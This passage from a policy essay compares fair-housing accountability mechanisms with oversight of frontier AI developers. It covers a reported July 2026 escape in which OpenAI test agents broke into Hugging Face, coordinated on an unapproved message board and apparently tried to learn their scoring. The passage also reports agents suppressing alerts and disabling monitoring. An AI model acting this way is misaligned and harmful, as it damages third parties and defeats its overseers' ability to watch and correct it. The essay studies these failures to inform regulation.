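The researchers also built disguised tests, in which the four applications differed in quality. They rotated the names across many sets so that each race appeared equally often with strong and weak applications. When the models answered in their own words, they described only 2% of these sets as fairness tests. With multiple-choice answers, they described 70% that way, but they also did so for 74% of sets with no racial contrast, so they evidently got the idea from the answer options.

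Recognition doesn't prove that a model changed its behavior. The models ranked all four candidates equally in every obvious test of race, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. Equal ranks are a reasonable response to nearly identical applications. Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid found disparities several times larger in disguised tests, but Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial gap in any of 36 planned comparisons, including the disguised ones.

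Still, if a model ranks everyone equally whatever their names in an obvious test, that doesn't show the model is fair. Housing testers could disguise their tests by giving renters different budgets, jobs and questions, and rotating the names among these profiles. They would then need a larger sample, because these differences add noise. In hiring, the first disguised test had a margin of error of about 0.17 places in the ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran reduced it to 0.05 by adding 12,000 candidate listings.

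They also added disparities of known size to the triage rankings to see whether their method would detect them. The method measured an added disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. Housing testers who run the same check would know how large a bias their own test could miss.

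## Which accountability mechanisms carry over to frontier developers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, describes hundreds of agents acting together for about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

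Nobody could have caught this by buying ads or sending paired prompts, because the agents ran on experimental models inside OpenAI. But the lawyers suing OpenAI need internal evidence and a remedy that someone can check, as the housing lawyers did.

| Mechanism | Housing result | Nearest frontier equivalent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with ordinary accounts | Exposed skewed ad delivery | Questioning a released model | For released models only |
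| Compelled disclosure | Discovery revealed how CrimSAFE worked | State laws, the EU code, subpoenas | Yes, if the duties cover near misses |
| Numerical target | Reduced racial skew in test ads | Developers' own risk thresholds | For safeguards, but not for rare disasters |
| Reviewer paid by the company | Confirmed Meta's arithmetic | Outside evaluators and proposed audits | Only with more access and independence |
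| Court supervision with an end date | Was due to end on June 27, 2026 | Court orders that states are seeking | Poorly, unless the terms can change |
| Restriction on use | Barred SafeRent from scoring voucher holders | Limits on minors' access | Where the company can identify the users |
| Developer liability | CoreLogic not liable | State suits against OpenAI | Better than in housing, for harm during testing |

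### What an ordinary account can reach

The researchers who bought ads on Facebook tested the same delivery system that landlords used, but someone who opens a ChatGPT account tests a released model with its safeguards on. California alleges that OpenAI omits or removes those safeguards while training and experimenting with its models. Someone with an account can find out how a chatbot treats voucher holders, but can't test the versions behind the July attack.

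People who test for dangerous behavior also have to act like dangerous users. A tester who keeps asking a model to break into networks may lose their account and possibly face a lawsuit. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two main state laws on frontier models, give outside researchers no such right.

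### What evaluators have been allowed to see

A few organizations have had much more access to models than an account holder gets. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, studied GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025. OpenAI let METR read some of the model's written reasoning and answered questions about its training. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication, so readers can't be sure the report includes everything METR wanted to say.

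In August 2026, METR also published its *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behavior and reasoning in the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring them. Ad researchers could measure a skew but not explain it, whereas METR also had evidence about motive. That evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what drives its behavior.

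The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards off. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Taxpayers fund the institute, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI's fees, but it needs developers' cooperation to get this kind of access.

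A voluntary framework under a June 2026 executive order gives the US government access to top models for up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's analysis that October. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. By contrast, Guidehouse's reports on Meta were narrow, but anyone could read them and find their weak points.

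### Who pays the reviewer, and who sets the questions

Meta proposed and paid its reviewer, Guidehouse, which worked mainly from totals Meta prepared. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of leading AI companies, recommends several protections against this kind of dependence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient firm. People would have to wait before moving between industry and auditing jobs. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

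These protections matter more for frontier models than they did for housing ads. Guidehouse is a large consulting firm with many other clients. If a specialist auditor had only five possible clients, each paying about the same, losing one would cost it a fifth of its income. If every developer instead paid a fee into a common fund and a regulator chose the auditor, most of the pressure to please clients would be removed.

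*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors set their own metrics instead of only validating a company's preferred ones. Guidehouse accepted the agreed sampling method even though that method raised Meta's coverage in simulations. An auditor with more freedom could have asked how many people saw the ads. But a company needs to know in advance what counts as compliance. The compliance metric should therefore be fixed beforehand, and the auditor should be free to publish others alongside it.

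Meta's latest settlement goes some way toward stronger independent auditing. In August 2026, less than ten days into a trial over harm to children, the company settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta and a committee of states must agree on an independent auditor, who will have access to staff, systems, raw data and internal documents and can take concerns directly to the states (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Guidehouse had none of these powers in its published reviews.

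The settlement is weaker in other ways. The auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding, although Meta must write a plan to correct any material weakness. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, the public will learn less from this auditor than it did from Guidehouse, even though this auditor sees nearly everything and Guidehouse saw very little.

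### What developers have to disclose

Carmen Arroyo's lawyers had to sue CoreLogic to find out how its software worked. Frontier developers now have to publish some information without a lawsuit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and release transparency reports, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law starts with transparency to build evidence for later regulation.

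New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services with power to write rules. This office could be more useful than any single disclosure duty because it can update its requirements as models change.

Both states also require developers to report serious incidents, but they define these narrowly. Under California's *SB 53*, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls counts if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's servers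 but hurt nobody might therefore not trigger a report.

This gap is serious because near misses are the best available evidence about disasters that haven't happened yet, and regulators need to hear about them. A broader definition would produce more minor reports, but the state could handle those with a short form and ask for details only when a pattern appears.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to hire an outside evaluator, only to disclose to what extent it used one. The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone suitable. The EU's AI Act, which underlies the code, lets the European Commission demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it and fine developers that refuse. These powers took effect in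 August 2026. They come closest to what HUD wanted from Facebook in 2018, when the two could not agree on access to user data.

Congress has not passed anything comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators could see experiments as they happened, which neither Guidehouse nor METR could do, but the evaluators might grow close to the people they were watching.

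### Discovery against OpenAI

In early August 2026, Iowa and 14 other states asked OpenAI for transparency about the Hugging Face attack, according to 1430 KASI's *Iowa, 14 Other States Asking for Transparency, Accountability, From Open AI* (2026). California sent subpoenas, and its complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but would not give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says it received public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

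OpenAI gives a different account. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company told reporters that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. Both accounts could be true, since a company can publish much about one attack while withholding the records of 80 others.

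In a lawsuit by California, a judge can order OpenAI to produce those records. Discovery may work better here than it did against CoreLogic, which had never recorded the race of most applicants. An agent usually leaves a log of its commands and often its reasoning, so the evidence probably exists if OpenAI kept it. The judge could order the company to preserve the logs at the start of the case.

The main discovery period in the CoreLogic case lasted 17 months. OpenAI would probably replace the models in question several times during a period that long. Lawyers can reduce the problem by asking about practices that outlast a model, such as who can switch off a safeguard, what happens when an alarm goes off, and how long the company keeps its logs.

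The number of cases should also help, because OpenAI might persuade one judge to limit discovery but is unlikely to persuade them all. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight states sued OpenAI on October 14 over ChatGPT's safety, using the same outside counsel and much of the same text. Together with Florida's suit from June, that put many of the same claims before nine state courts. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports another suit. But most of these suits are about children and harmful advice, so only part of what they uncover will concern dangerous agents. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

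### When secrecy protects the public

Protecting trade secrets was a weak reason to withhold a tenant score from an expert bound by confidentiality. Frontier developers have a better reason to keep some records private. OpenAI said its agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A complete log of that attack could teach someone else to repeat it. A leaked copy of the model would do more harm, and a court could not reverse the leak.

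Courts already have ways to examine confidential evidence. In patent cases, experts often read an opponent's source code in a guarded room, on a computer with no internet connection. An expert could read agent logs the same way, and a judge could check in private whether the company's redactions were justified. If the logs revealed a software vulnerability, publication could wait until the software's owner had fixed it.

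These arrangements make discovery slower and more expensive, and they leave the public dependent on the few people allowed to see the evidence. But companies could publish much of what matters without helping an attacker, including the number of incidents, how long each lasted, who noticed it and what the company changed. SB 53 has a sensible rule for redactions in published documents. A developer may remove material to protect security or trade secrets, but must explain what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

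### What a target could measure

Meta's target worked because impressions could be counted for every housing ad and compared with the ad's eligible audience. A general-purpose model has no equivalent measure or baseline, because it writes code, answers medical questions and plans holidays, and no single type of decision represents all of these uses.

There is also no agreed baseline. If a model refuses 30% of questions about viruses, a biology teacher may think that is far too many and a security official may think it is far too few. The same question might come from a student or from someone planning an attack. SB 53 requires developers to describe the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, but lets each company choose its own.

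Severe harms are also too rare for an auditor to check easily against a target rate. Suppose a developer promises that its agents will escape no more than once in a million runs. If an auditor checks a million runs and finds no escapes, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at the 95% confidence level. The auditor would need about three million runs without an escape to support the promise, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

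Even when incidents are common, a count of them is hard to interpret without the total number of runs. OpenAI's 80 losses of control would be alarming if they came from 100,000 runs, a rate of one in 1,250, but the rate would be one in 1.25 million if there were 100 million runs. The state's complaint gives no total in its summary of the incidents, so readers can't tell which rate is closer.

Targets make more sense for safeguards. A reviewer could stage 1,000 escapes in a closed environment and count how many the company's monitors catch. If the monitors caught 990, the detection rate would be 99%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The reviewer could also measure how long each alarm took, which seems important because California alleges that OpenAI missed an attack that lasted more than two days.

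If the parties wrote the monitoring target carelessly, it would have the same flaws as Meta's. Meta could leave the largest 19% of ads above the threshold for race and still meet its target. A developer that had to monitor 99% of a million runs could leave 10,000 unmonitored, and those might be the 10,000 most dangerous. The July attack involved far fewer agents than that, so all of them could go unmonitored under such a target. Separate targets for risky experiments would fix this, just as Imana and colleagues proposed separate targets for large ads.

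Frontier models also create a problem that Meta's ad auction didn't, because agents may be able to change the alert counts an auditor relies on. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The monitors and their records would have to run on systems the agents can't reach, and the auditor would have to test that separation before trusting the count.

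### Orders that can keep up

A judge approved Meta's housing settlement in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The settlement's four years of supervision were reasonable for an advertising system that kept doing the same job, but a similar order written that June for language models would have described products that hardly anyone uses now.

No court yet supervises a frontier developer in this way, but several states want one to. In September, Florida asked for an order that would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A federal judge had sent the case back to state court earlier that month, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT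 safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the October suits would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values.

A judge would struggle to enforce a condition that a developer demonstrate alignment, because researchers have no accepted way to do so. The order would amount to a ban or, if the judge accepted weak evidence, require very little. Meta and the government faced a milder version of this problem in 2022. They signed a settlement first, tested the system for six months and then agreed on numerical limits. A judge could likewise order tests now and set the limits later, with a review whenever the company trains a much more capable model.

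Restrictions on who can use a model are easier to write. SafeRent can't give landlords a score for voucher holders, which works because landlords usually know who has a voucher. A rule keeping minors off ChatGPT would be similar, but OpenAI would have to determine each user's age. Meta's August settlement requires it, within a year, to distinguish children, teenagers and adults to a set standard of accuracy, so there will soon be evidence on whether such a rule works at scale.

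The method is much less useful against hackers or terrorists, who don't identify themselves and whose requests can look like a security researcher's. It also fails once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone with a copy can run the model without permission.

A restriction on one company may also move the risk to another. OpenAI complains that California is singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. In the August settlement, about $5 billion of Meta's potential $17.1 billion payment depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. To address this problem in AI, states could write a similar clause, although it would give the first company to settle a reason to want its rivals restricted.

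### Would CoreLogic's defense work for a model developer?

CoreLogic won because WinnResidential stood between its software and Mikhail Arroyo's rejection. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit was interpreting the Fair Housing Act, so its ruling doesn't bind state courts deciding nuisance or consumer protection claims. A developer could still cite its reasoning, and how far that would help depends on who acts after the developer:

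| How the harm happens | Who acts after the developer | Would the reasoning protect the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attack another company during testing | Nobody | Hardly at all |
| A chatbot rejects voucher holders on a landlord's instructions | The landlord | Probably |
| A chatbot steers renters by race without being told to | A landlord who may not know | Doubtful |
| A user gets help planning a crime | The user | Probably, unless another duty applies |
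| An agent does damage after a user clicks "approve" | The user | Depends on what the user could see |

The July attack falls in the top row. OpenAI chose the models, removed their safeguards and built the environment they escaped from. After that, only its own agents acted, and they can't be sued. California argues that the attack was foreseeable. Foreseeability was not enough against CoreLogic, but California doesn't have to rely on it alone, because no other company made a decision between OpenAI's choices and the attack.

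The state's public nuisance claim against OpenAI, which alleges an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public, may also be stronger because a California appeals court has taken a broader view of causation than the Second Circuit. In 2017 it held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, even though other people had bought the paint and put it on the walls. But the paint companies had promoted a use they knew was dangerous, and OpenAI will say that it never wanted its agents to attack anyone.

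The company has a stronger defense when a user commits the crime. A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defense that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment, which the widow argues can't protect its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The gunman chose to commit the crime, just as WinnResidential chose its CrimSAFE settings. But CrimSAFE passed on existing records, while ChatGPT wrote its replies, so the outcome may depend on what those replies contained.

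Approval buttons may become the most contested part of holding developers accountable. In the National Housing Law Project's *Arroyo Opening Brief* (2023), Arroyo's lawyers argued that a landlord's power to override CrimSAFE did not break the chain of causation, but they lost. A developer could use that result by making its agents ask permission before each risky step. If a user approves 200 requests a day without understanding them, those approvals are about as meaningful as the on-site manager's reading of "Record(s) Found." Courts should look at how often users refuse, which the developer can measure. The SAFE AI Act would settle much of this argument in advance by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

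The states that sued OpenAI in October primarily claim that it described its products as safe when they were not. They have to prove that the statements were misleading, which is usually easier than proving that a model caused a particular death. The Equal Rights Center used the same approach against Meta's ad delivery in the District of Columbia.

This approach has a weakness, because a company can avoid making false promises by promising less. California's SB 53 helps by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and by barring them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, just as only the Justice Department could enforce Meta's housing settlement, so no tenant or nonprofit can take over if a future attorney general loses interest.

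In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition statute. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order against all five, so no company could say it had been singled out. Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet that requirement by diverting resources to fight an unfair practice, as long as it didn't spend them on the lawsuit. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center lost in federal court on nearly the same theory.

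The penalties in California's own case are hard to predict. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, less than twice Meta's $115,054 housing penalty. If the court instead counted one violation per misled customer, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the challenged practices, which could matter more than either penalty.

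### The case for ignoring the housing experience

A skeptic could accept all of this and still think the housing cases encourage the wrong habits. Fair housing enforcers had a clear law, victims who could come forward, and harms that a later order could at least partly repair. They also had more than six years between ProPublica's first ad and Meta's numerical targets, though the delay hurt people looking for apartments. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, the harm would spread too quickly for enforcers to spend years negotiating a better metric.

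On this view, imitating the housing cases could be harmful. A regulator looking for something to count will count what is common, such as rude answers or small racial gaps, and may neglect the rare event that matters most. A company that passes every review will then seem safer than it is. The threat of damages won't deter the company enough either, because it can't pay for a harm larger than everything it owns. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

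This argument is right about disasters. A settlement afterward would not be an adequate response to one, and a target that allows failure in 19% of cases is far too lax for an agent that can attack hospitals. For those risks, approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, makes more sense than any of the mechanisms in the housing cases.

But most of the frontier failures now in court are repeated, fairly similar incidents that companies can log and count, rather than disasters. The nonprofits list agents that tried to hack a university library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are more like the skewed ads than a pandemic, and investigators can use the same tools on them: compelled records, staged tests and a reviewer who answers to someone other than the company.

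It is uncertain whether fixing small incidents prevents large ones. A monitor that catches ordinary escapes might also catch a catastrophic one, since both involve an agent reaching a system it was supposed to stay out of. But a more capable agent might learn to avoid the behavior the monitor detects. According to Boone, OpenAI's own research has found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A good record with this year's agents is therefore limited evidence about next year's.
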